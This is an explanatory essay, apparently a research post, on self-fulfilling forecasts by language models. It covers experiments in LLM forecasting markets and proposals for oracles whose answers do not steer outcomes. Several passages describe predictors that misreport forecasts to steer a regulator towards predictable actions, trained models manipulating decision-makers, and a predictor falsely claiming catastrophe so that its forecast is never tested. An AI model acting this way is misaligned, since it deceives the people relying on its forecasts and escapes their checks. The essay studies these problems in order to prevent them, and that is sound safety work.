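Economists have put language models in markets where the price depends on the forecasts. In the simplest version, from *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 each forecast the next price in each of 50 rounds and earned more for smaller errors. In one kind of market, higher forecasts raised the price, as with shares. In the other, they lowered it, as when farmers who expect a high price plant too much. The models were told which kind of market they were in. The price was (20/21)(a + 3) in the first market and (20/21)(123 − a) in the second, plus a little noise, where a is the average forecast. Without the noise, the price in either market would equal the average forecast only at 60.

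When higher forecasts lowered the price, GPT-4 reached 60 in 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 in about 25. People in the original experiment typically took fewer than ten. Repeating the last price as the forecast would have been much slower. It would remove only about 5% of the error each round, so going from 20 points off to one would take 61 rounds. The models therefore probably moved their forecasts only part of the way towards each new price, which damps the swings between too high and too low. GPT-4 settled only when it could see its reasoning from several earlier rounds, not just the latest one.

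When higher forecasts raised the price, GPT-4 narrowly missed 60, settling slightly above it, while GPT-3.5 went through long swings without settling. A near miss can persist because it produces very little error. If everyone forecasts 63, the price comes out at 62.9, and the error is smaller than the noise, so the forecasters have almost no reason to change their forecasts.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to posing a choice between fixed points, because its market has many self-consistent series of prices. Again there were six forecasters and 50 rounds. Today's price was (a + 3)/1.05, where a is now the average forecast of tomorrow's price, 3 is the dividend and the interest rate is 5%. If everyone always forecasts 60, the price stays at 60. But a price of 100 is also consistent if everyone expects 102 tomorrow, 104.1 the day after, and so on, with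 the excess over 60 growing by 5% a round. The models were told that higher forecasts would raise demand for the asset, but they were not given the equation. They were also not told about a cap of 1,000 on forecasts until a model tried to exceed it.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets made up entirely of copies of itself:

- Three of them, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, kept the price at 60 or very close to it.
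- Five produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Four of these did so in every run, and Qwen3-32B in 40% of runs.
- The other seven did neither, and most of their forecasts were biased.

The bubbles mostly grew faster than a self-consistent series would, because the models were extrapolating a trend. OpenAI's o3 may be an exception, since a statistical test showed faster growth in only one of its six runs. But the test covered only a few rounds of each bubble, so this is poor evidence that o3's bubbles were self-consistent.

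The results changed when the researchers put six different models in the same market. Two of the six formed bubbles in markets containing only their own copies. In 50 runs with the same six models and the same instructions, a bubble formed in about half. Some markets were stable for 25 rounds and then became volatile. Random variation in the models' answers was enough to determine whether the price stayed near 60 or rose to more than five times that.

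The three models that kept to 60 may have solved for the simplest fixed point, or they may have divided the dividend by the interest rate, which gives the textbook value of such an asset and does not depend on anyone's forecasts. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini also recognised the human experiment, published in 2008, on which the market was based. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price equation, although nobody had given it that equation.

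Saxena and colleagues found better evidence that these two models took account of other forecasters when they grouped each one separately with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles. Each began at 60, then switched to following the trend because that could earn it more. Gemini-3-Flash estimated what the others would forecast and adjusted its own forecast to match. It earned an average of 536 points a round out of a possible 1,300, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini.

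Neither experiment shows whether a model accounts for the effect of its own forecast. In the first, raising one forecast by ten points changed the price by only 1.6, so a model that predicted the other five forecasts correctly but ignored its own influence would be almost as accurate. In the second, a forecast of tomorrow's price moves today's price, so it can affect its own target only through how the forecasters react. An experimenter could test this by letting a single model's forecast set the price.

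*Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026) gives language models increasingly full accounts of the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, in which prices change what investors believe and their beliefs change prices. It then measures how well the models forecast the market's direction in two historical booms and busts. This can show whether a model uses the theory, but not whether it can account for its own influence, because its forecasts can't change past prices.

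### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a more direct test in 2023. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model favours simple experiments, it may be choosing futures that are easy to predict. In a second version, they would tell it that they will ignore its answer. There seems to be no published result for this test, although some of their other questions now have at least partial answers, such as whether models recognise their own text and how a model's predictions about itself differ from its predictions about AI in general. The test would also miss a model that picks among fixed points by habit, without any preference for simple outcomes.

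The bank example would be a sharper test because different procedures give different numbers. Suppose researchers give a model the table of announced and true chances of a run, and tell it that the chance is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast. They also tell it that a newspaper will print its answer and that the answer will be scored logarithmically.

| Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
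| 30% | It ignores the effect of publication |
| 27.3% | It allows for readers' reaction to 30%, but not to the new figure |
| 14.6%, 50% or 85.4% | It looks for a forecast that will come true |
| 6.4% or 93.6% | It looks for the best score |

Varying the question would show why a model gives one fixed point rather than another. If a note from a colleague suggests 45% in one version and 55% in another, a model that corrects a first guess a few times will end up on different sides of 50%. Asking for the chance that the bank stays open, instead of the chance that it closes, would distinguish a habit of giving low numbers from a preference for a calm outcome. Replacing the bank with a lamp that turns blue or green would remove any reason to prefer one outcome. The researchers should also change the curve between trials, so that 50% is not always a fixed point and a model can't rely on figures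 it has seen before.

The researchers would need many answers from each model. With 200 fresh answers to each version, the difference between two shares near one half has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a hint that changed 10% or more of the answers would probably be detectable. The researchers could also ask other copies of the model which figure it will announce. If most predict 14.6% but the model usually announces 85.4%, the copies either don't share a reliable rule for breaking the tie or can't report it.

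All of this tests how a model uses a curve it has been given. A model may be perfect at finding the point where two columns of a table match without allowing for its own influence when a customer asks an ordinary question. A second experiment would therefore leave out the table and any mention of feedback. Researchers would give the model several hundred records of simulated banks, each showing a randomly chosen published forecast and what then happened to the bank. They would tell half the copies of the model that their forecast will be published and the other half that it will be sealed in a file. If both halves give the same answers, the model is ignoring its influence, even if it solved the table exercise every time.

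A model might still behave differently if it suspects a test, and simulated depositors are simpler than real ones. The results could also depend on the subject. If nearly every model chose 14.6% for the bank, that might be because models have learned that a bank run is bad for almost everyone. We could then infer little about which forecast they would choose for rents, where people's interests conflict.

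## Can the self-reference be taken out of the question?

If developers can't tell which self-consistent forecast a model will announce, they could try asking it a question with only one right answer, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Several proposals aim to give questions about bank runs and share prices a single right answer too, either by cutting the link between forecast and outcome or by trying to make the predictor ignore it.

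The bank with self-consistent forecasts of 14.6%, 50% and 85.4% is a good test for these proposals. Suppose again that the chance of a run is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast.

### Hiding some of the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, a predictor that forecasts what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. One round might go like this:

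1. A newspaper asks for the chance of a run this month, and the predictor answers.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, which it does one time in a hundred.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the operators switch the predictor off without scoring it. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If the device does hide the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see whether a run happens, then scores the answer.

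The predictor is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Its answer can't change the chance of a run in that case, which is 30%, so its best answer is 30%.

Training on these hidden rounds can correct a predictor in a way that training on old records cannot. Suppose a predictor expects publication and answers 14.6%, but runs happen in 30% of the hidden rounds. It then scores worse than it would have by answering 30%. It would take about 140 hidden rounds for the difference in the quadratic penalty to reach twice its standard error. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the predictor would have to answer about 14,000 questions. Rubi and Johannes warn that this kind of training can be slow and expensive.

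The automatic system must also have access to the outcome. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors have to test it even in the hidden rounds.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the device hid the forecast, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If the forecast was published, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, while the self-consistent forecast was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when the forecast was hidden, but not when it was published. Even a perfectly trained network would have a root-mean-square error of about four on published forecasts.

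Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who asks a question expects to read the answer, so a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world. For the share price, it would answer 60%, but publishing that answer would raise the true chance to 70%. The counterfactual figure may still be what people need from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that our own response will prove wrong. The 2014 Ebola projection was useful in this way because it assumed no further intervention.

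*Counterfactual Planning* also proposes a version in which the device hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. The operators could then read every real answer but would have no real hidden rounds for checking the system's accuracy.

### What happens if someone asks again?

The method depends on nobody getting the answer some other way. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the device hides the first answer, because the first oracle might anticipate this. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably ask anyway, perhaps in different words, because they want answers to all their questions.

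Suppose the newspaper's editors respond to each hidden answer by asking a fresh copy of the predictor, and continue until they get an answer they can publish. Every copy is in the same position, so let each one answer p. If the device hides a copy's answer, there is a 99% chance that the editors will publish the next copy's answer, which makes the chance of a run f(p). There is a 1% chance that the device will hide that answer too, and the chance of a run is then whatever the next copy forecasts for that case, which is p. So

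p = 0.99f(p) + 0.01p,

which simplifies to p = f(p). All three fixed points are back, even though each copy is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

If the editors agree to ask at most twice, the second copy answers 30%, because nobody will publish anything if the device hides that answer. The first copy predicts that the editors will publish the 30%, so it answers 27.3%. Each further attempt adds another step, as in a predictor that simulates itself to a limited depth.

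A hidden forecast can also leak through answers to other questions. For example, a published forecast of next week's withdrawals could reveal most of what a hidden forecast of a bank run contained. Hiding the October answer about the company's annual report doesn't help even if nobody asks again, because the same model writes both the answer and the report.

### Imagining a world without predictors

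Developers could instead ask what would happen if the predictor didn't exist. This removes the predictor's own forecast from the question, but other predictors may still publish theirs. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that people will read the other's forecast but not its own.

If two newspapers did this for the bank, each ignoring its own influence, their forecasts a and b would settle only when a = f(b) and b = f(a). The solutions are for both to forecast 14.6%, both 50% or both 85.4%, and all three values are fixed points of f.

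Rubi and Johannes write that only fixed points are equilibria for such a pair. That is true for curves that never fall, such as the bank's, but not for all others. With f(p) = 1 − p, one predictor could settle on 90% and the other on 10%, and each would be right if people read only the other's forecast. If people read both and react to the average, the true chance is 50% and both forecasts are wrong.

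Even if no other predictor exists yet, people may build one. Rubi and Johannes point out that an important question is evidence that people want an oracle's answer. A predictor that imagines a world without itself may therefore expect people in that world to build a replacement. The replacement would reason the same way, and the chain of imagined oracles could again end at a fixed point.

To prevent this, we could ask about a world where nobody can build an oracle. Rubi and Johannes think this would work, but that world may be too different from ours to be useful. Its researchers might still produce good work on AI safety, but its governments would have no reason to develop policies for delaying powerful AI. It's also hard to decide what counts as an oracle, since trading programs and ordinary investors make self-fulfilling predictions too. Nobody knows how to train a predictor to answer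 this question, because developers can't observe what happens in a world without oracles.

A commenter on their post suggested a smaller change, in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, as if by a law of nature. People would then gain nothing by building a replacement. Another commenter replied that if one oracle gave no answer, people would build another that did. The second commenter thought that ruling out answers from every oracle would take something like a *logical counterfactual*, which asks what would follow if a fact of logic or mathematics were different. The first commenter's idea does remove the motive to rebuild, but a world where people can read everything except a forecast is still very strange, and developers can't collect training data from it either.

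If a predictor has to assume that everyone ignores a powerful forecasting system, it may conclude that a hostile AI has taken over. To make ignoring the forecast more believable, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring it if a random number generator produces a certain result. The predictor would then make its forecast for a world in which that result came up.

But the predictor may assign some probability to tampering with the generator. Suppose it gives a one in a thousand chance that a hostile AI controls the generator and always makes it produce the "ignore" result. If an honest generator produces that result one time in a hundred, the predictor should put the chance of tampering at about 9% when the result is "ignore". If an honest generator produces it one time in a million, the chance is 99.9%. So if people make ignored answers very rare, the world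 the predictor has to imagine becomes one where tampering is likely.

Even if the predictor trusts the generator, other systems may predict what the predictor would have output and publish their predictions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that developers probably need to ask about a world with no powerful AI.

### Asking only about the past

Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing the self-reference by asking the predictor only about times before it existed. If its training data stop in March and developers finish building it in October, they could ask about the months in between, which its forecasts cannot affect. They can train it for such questions by holding back later records and scoring its predictions against them.

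A forecast of last May would have little practical value. Hubinger and colleagues are more interested in asking about an altered past, for example how a field of research would have developed if events had made powerful AI unlikely. The predictor could then describe decades of research by people who had no AI. However, developers can't check such an answer against records, and a predictor that has learned what really happened may be poor at predicting an alternative.

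The predictor also has one fact about the months after its training data end, namely that somebody built it. Suppose a user asks how the company that built it would have fared if its investors had pulled out in May. The predictor might treat its own existence as fixed and predict that the investors soon came back. Limiting the questions to the period before October doesn't fully solve this, because the predictor might be uncertain about when its developers finished it, or might base its answer on a hypothetical past in which they finished it sooner.

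Similar predictors may also have influenced the past. If an earlier version of the model drafted a report in June, the October model's answer is still evidence of what that report contains. This is one reason Hubinger and colleagues again prefer to imagine a world without powerful AI. They think a prediction about an altered past may be tolerable if it would be self-fulfilling only in that imagined world, unless the predictor finds predictions that would also be self-fulfilling in ours.

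### Replacing the forecast with a simple one

A world without predictors differs from ours partly because people in it have no forecasts to consult. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the predictor in the imagined world with a simpler one that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The real predictor then forecasts how people would react to those probabilities. A predictor might adopt such a stand-in unprompted, as an earlier section described, but here the developers choose it and can publish their choice.

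If the simple forecast for the bank is s, the predictor answers f(s). This is always a single number, because the predictor doesn't have to account for its own answer. Publishing f(s) changes the chance of a run again.

| Simple forecast | Predictor's answer | True chance after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 72.7% | 75.4% |
| 90% | 87.8% | 86.7% |

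All the answers in the table are within three percentage points of the true chance, but they range from 12.2% to 87.8% depending on the simple forecast. Because the errors are small, people checking the predictor's record might see nothing wrong with any of the answers and miss that whoever set the simple forecast had largely decided whether the bank would survive.

Rubi and Johannes warn that letting the predictor influence which substitute the developers use would be dangerous. They also think specifying one could be quite easy. For example, a regulator could require every newspaper to use the average rate of bank runs over the past fifty years. The predictor would still need to learn how depositors react, but it could learn this from records of other published forecasts. The method works best when the response function is fairly flat, because the answer then depends little on the substitute.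 With half the bank's sensitivity, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4(3p² − 2p³), simple forecasts of 10% and 90% would produce answers of 31.1% and 68.9%.

### Asking what follows from an action

A regulator deciding whether to rescue a bank can ask how likely a run is if she lends the bank money now, and how likely it is if she doesn't. She may not need to know the overall chance of a run. In the comments on John Maxwell's 2019 post, Bunthut suggested asking only about actions that people would take immediately, before they could learn anything beyond the prediction itself. The right answer to "what happens if I do Y now?" then doesn't depend on whether the person goes on to do Y.

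Bunthut noted that this doesn't work when many people act on predictions of their own. It also fails if the regulator's answer becomes public, because depositors may react to the forecast as well as to the loan. She could instead ask what effect lending the money and publishing a figure of 20% would have. That question has one right answer, but she then has to decide which figure to publish.

Predictions about actions can also influence which action people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains the problem with an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. To adapt it to the bank, suppose a loan would have a 50% chance of saving the bank and a public guarantee would have a 25% chance. The regulator picks the plan with the better forecast and scores the predictor only on that plan.

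If the predictor's forecasts are honest, the regulator chooses the loan, and the expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the predictor instead gives the loan only a 20% chance of success, she chooses the guarantee. The honest forecast of 25% for the guarantee then has a better expected score, −0.562, because the guarantee's outcome is less uncertain than the loan's even chance. The regulator never tries the loan, so she never finds out that its forecast was false.

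Othman and Sandholm proved that this is a general problem. With one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker gets honest forecasts and always takes the action she would most prefer. A rule that rewards some outcomes more than others could help, but she would have to write her preferences into it.

Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the other's. An outcome that is easy to predict raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the regulator towards it. Suppose both give the loan 20% and the guarantee 25%. The regulator chooses the guarantee, and each gets a reward of zero. If one of them instead gives the loan its true 50%, and the regulator goes by the more favourable forecast for each plan, she chooses the loan. The honest predictor then expects to beat the other by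 0.223, so lying together is not an equilibrium.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the decision-maker takes the best action and both predictors report honestly on it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only *zero-sum* rules like this one, in which one predictor's gain is the other's loss, can guarantee this. The predictors may still be somewhat wrong about actions she doesn't take, because nobody checks those forecasts.

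The question also has to describe the action in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to choose but leaves out what to order. If the predictor says the professor won't enjoy the meal, the professor might order something cheap, which could make the prediction come true. More detail means more possible actions, but the decision-maker can narrow them down by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining list with the other. With 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons.

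Hudson tested zero-sum training on simulated decisions with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Hudson deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice, so the training had no stop-gradient to prevent this. Models trained on their own scores steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions and so became very accurate about the chosen ones. But their accuracy across all the actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving.

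Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. It worked better when the two competing predictions differed slightly than when they were identical. With identical predictions, it did about as well as training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice.

These decisions were very simple, and the main theorem assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. Different information could bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose one predictor learns that the guarantee would succeed 40% of the time, while its rival still estimates 25%. If the first predictor reports 51%, the regulator chooses the guarantee over the better loan. Exaggerating makes its forecast less accurate, but it still expects to outscore its rival by about 0.03, whereas the two would have tied on the loan. A rival that suspected this could protect itself by changing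 its own forecast.

Hudson published the work at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, and lists the case where predictors have different information as an open problem. In an online discussion, Hudson said that nobody yet knew how closely the predictors had to agree for the incentives to work. Another worry raised there was that a predictor might learn to predict that an action would destroy the world, because people would then never take the action and test the prediction.

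### Ignoring consequences altogether

All these questions leave the predictor free to choose its answer for other reasons. Rubi and Johannes compare the predictor to a person discussing whether Harry Potter could beat Superman. She knows the fight is imaginary, but may choose an answer to impress her friends. Similarly, a predictor asked about an imaginary world could choose its answer to influence the real one.

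A consequence-blind predictor would not do this, because it ignores all such influence. Hubinger and colleagues think this is a good goal but hard to define. A forecast can affect its own outcome through its readers, or through other AI systems that predict it. It can also change which questions people ask next, and it is evidence of what similar systems will forecast. A definition that leaves out any of these still allows some influence.

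Rubi and Johannes describe the ideal as a *lonely* form of causal decision theory. A lonely predictor ignores what its forecast reveals about similar systems, and it also ignores how its forecast affects anyone else's behaviour and therefore the outcome. But Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers can control which decision theory a model learns, or that a decision theory is the right way to describe a predictor.

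Developers could also try to remove the predictor's information about its own existence. They would need tools good enough to find that information inside the model, or training data without any clues to it. Rubi and Johannes note that a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" could be enough for the model to infer that it exists.

Testing is also hard, because a predictor may give the share a 60% chance when developers seal its answer and 80% when they publish it simply because it models "the newspaper's system" without recognising that system as itself. Rubi and Johannes would still call this predictor consequence-blind. It can still output a fixed point, so developers who want a single answer would also have to specify what it should assume about the system that resembles it.

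### Accepting the influence and fixing the rule

Work on Scientist AI has moved away from asking the predictor to assume that it has no influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed questions that assume the system's output has no effect, for instance because someone deletes the output immediately. It warned that if this assumption contradicts the training data, almost any probability could look valid. As a safeguard, a second copy of the system would judge whether showing people the answer might do harm, but would not change the answer.

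According to Heitzig, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still favoured counterfactual questions. A few months later, Bengio and colleagues instead let their predictor, which they call *disinterested*, forecast the effects of its own published answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, which is developing the design, compares a predictor with a stake in the outcome to someone who plays for Brazil in the World Cup while trying to predict it. Such a player could make a forecast of defeat come true by playing badly.

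Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail that compares the chance of harm if the system publishes an answer with the chance if it stays silent. The guardrail measures both in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if publishing would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. Suppose the developers count a bank run as harm and set the limit at 1. Publishing 85.4% raises the log-odds by 2.6 compared with silence, so the guardrail withholds it. It allows both 50%, which raises them by 0.85, and 14.6%, which lowers them, but doesn't choose between the two.

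Heitzig proposes to remove that choice by having the system report a set of probabilities. It isn't enough to require that the true chance falls somewhere in the set, because the set containing only 14.6% and the set containing only 85.4% both qualify. Heitzig therefore also considers readers who narrow the set down and act on part of it. If f(C) is the true chance when readers act on the set C, the answer must satisfy

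C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

C contains exactly the chances that could result when readers act on some part of C. An empty set counts as a refusal to answer, so C must include the chance of a run if the system publishes nothing. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the system reports that one.

For a single probability, Heitzig simplifies the set to a range, which includes some values only because they are limits of the set or fill gaps in it. If a higher forecast leads people to make the event more likely, the range runs from the event's probability when no forecast is announced to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast from there. This range is 60% to 80% for the share price, and 14.6% to 30% for the bank, provided depositors react to a range as they would to some single figure within it.

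The predictor has no choice to make, but a small difference in the world can still change the answer. If the chance of a run under silence were 49%, the range would be 14.6% to 49%, but if it were 51%, the range would be 51% to 85.4%. Heitzig therefore offers another version that includes every self-consistent figure, which would give 14.6% to 85.4% for the bank. This version treats the three fixed points equally but gives depositors very little information.

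Developers can't simply train a predictor to output these ranges, because proper scoring rules for sets are hard to design. Separate software would have to calculate the ranges from the predictor's estimates of how people would react. And most existing records show how people reacted to single forecasts, not to ranges.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Does it give a single answer? | Is the answer about the real world? | Can developers train for it? |
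|---|---|---|---|
| Hide some answers at random | Yes, unless people ask again or consult similar predictors | No, it assumes nobody reads the answer | Yes, but slowly |
| Imagine a world without powerful AI | Yes, if the predictor accepts the premise | No, and the difference may be large | No known method |
| Ask only about the past | Usually, unless similar predictors were already active | Yes for the actual past, no for an altered one | Yes for the actual past |
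| Substitute a simple forecast | Yes, once somebody chooses the substitute | Nearly, if readers' reactions are mild | Partly, from records of reactions to forecasts |
| Ask what follows from an action | Yes for each fully described action | Yes for the action people take | Yes, but so far only in simple simulations |
| Make the predictor consequence-blind | Not necessarily | It depends on what the predictor assumes about itself | No known method |

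Asking about actions does best on all three counts when one person makes the decision and keeps the forecast private. The regulator choosing between a loan and a guarantee is close to this case. A newspaper that publishes a forecast for thousands of depositors can't ask separately about everything they might do. It could instead use a substitute forecast and publish it with the resulting answer, so that readers could see how much the answer depended on the substitute. But someone would still have to choose the substitute, and the depositors might start reacting to it too.
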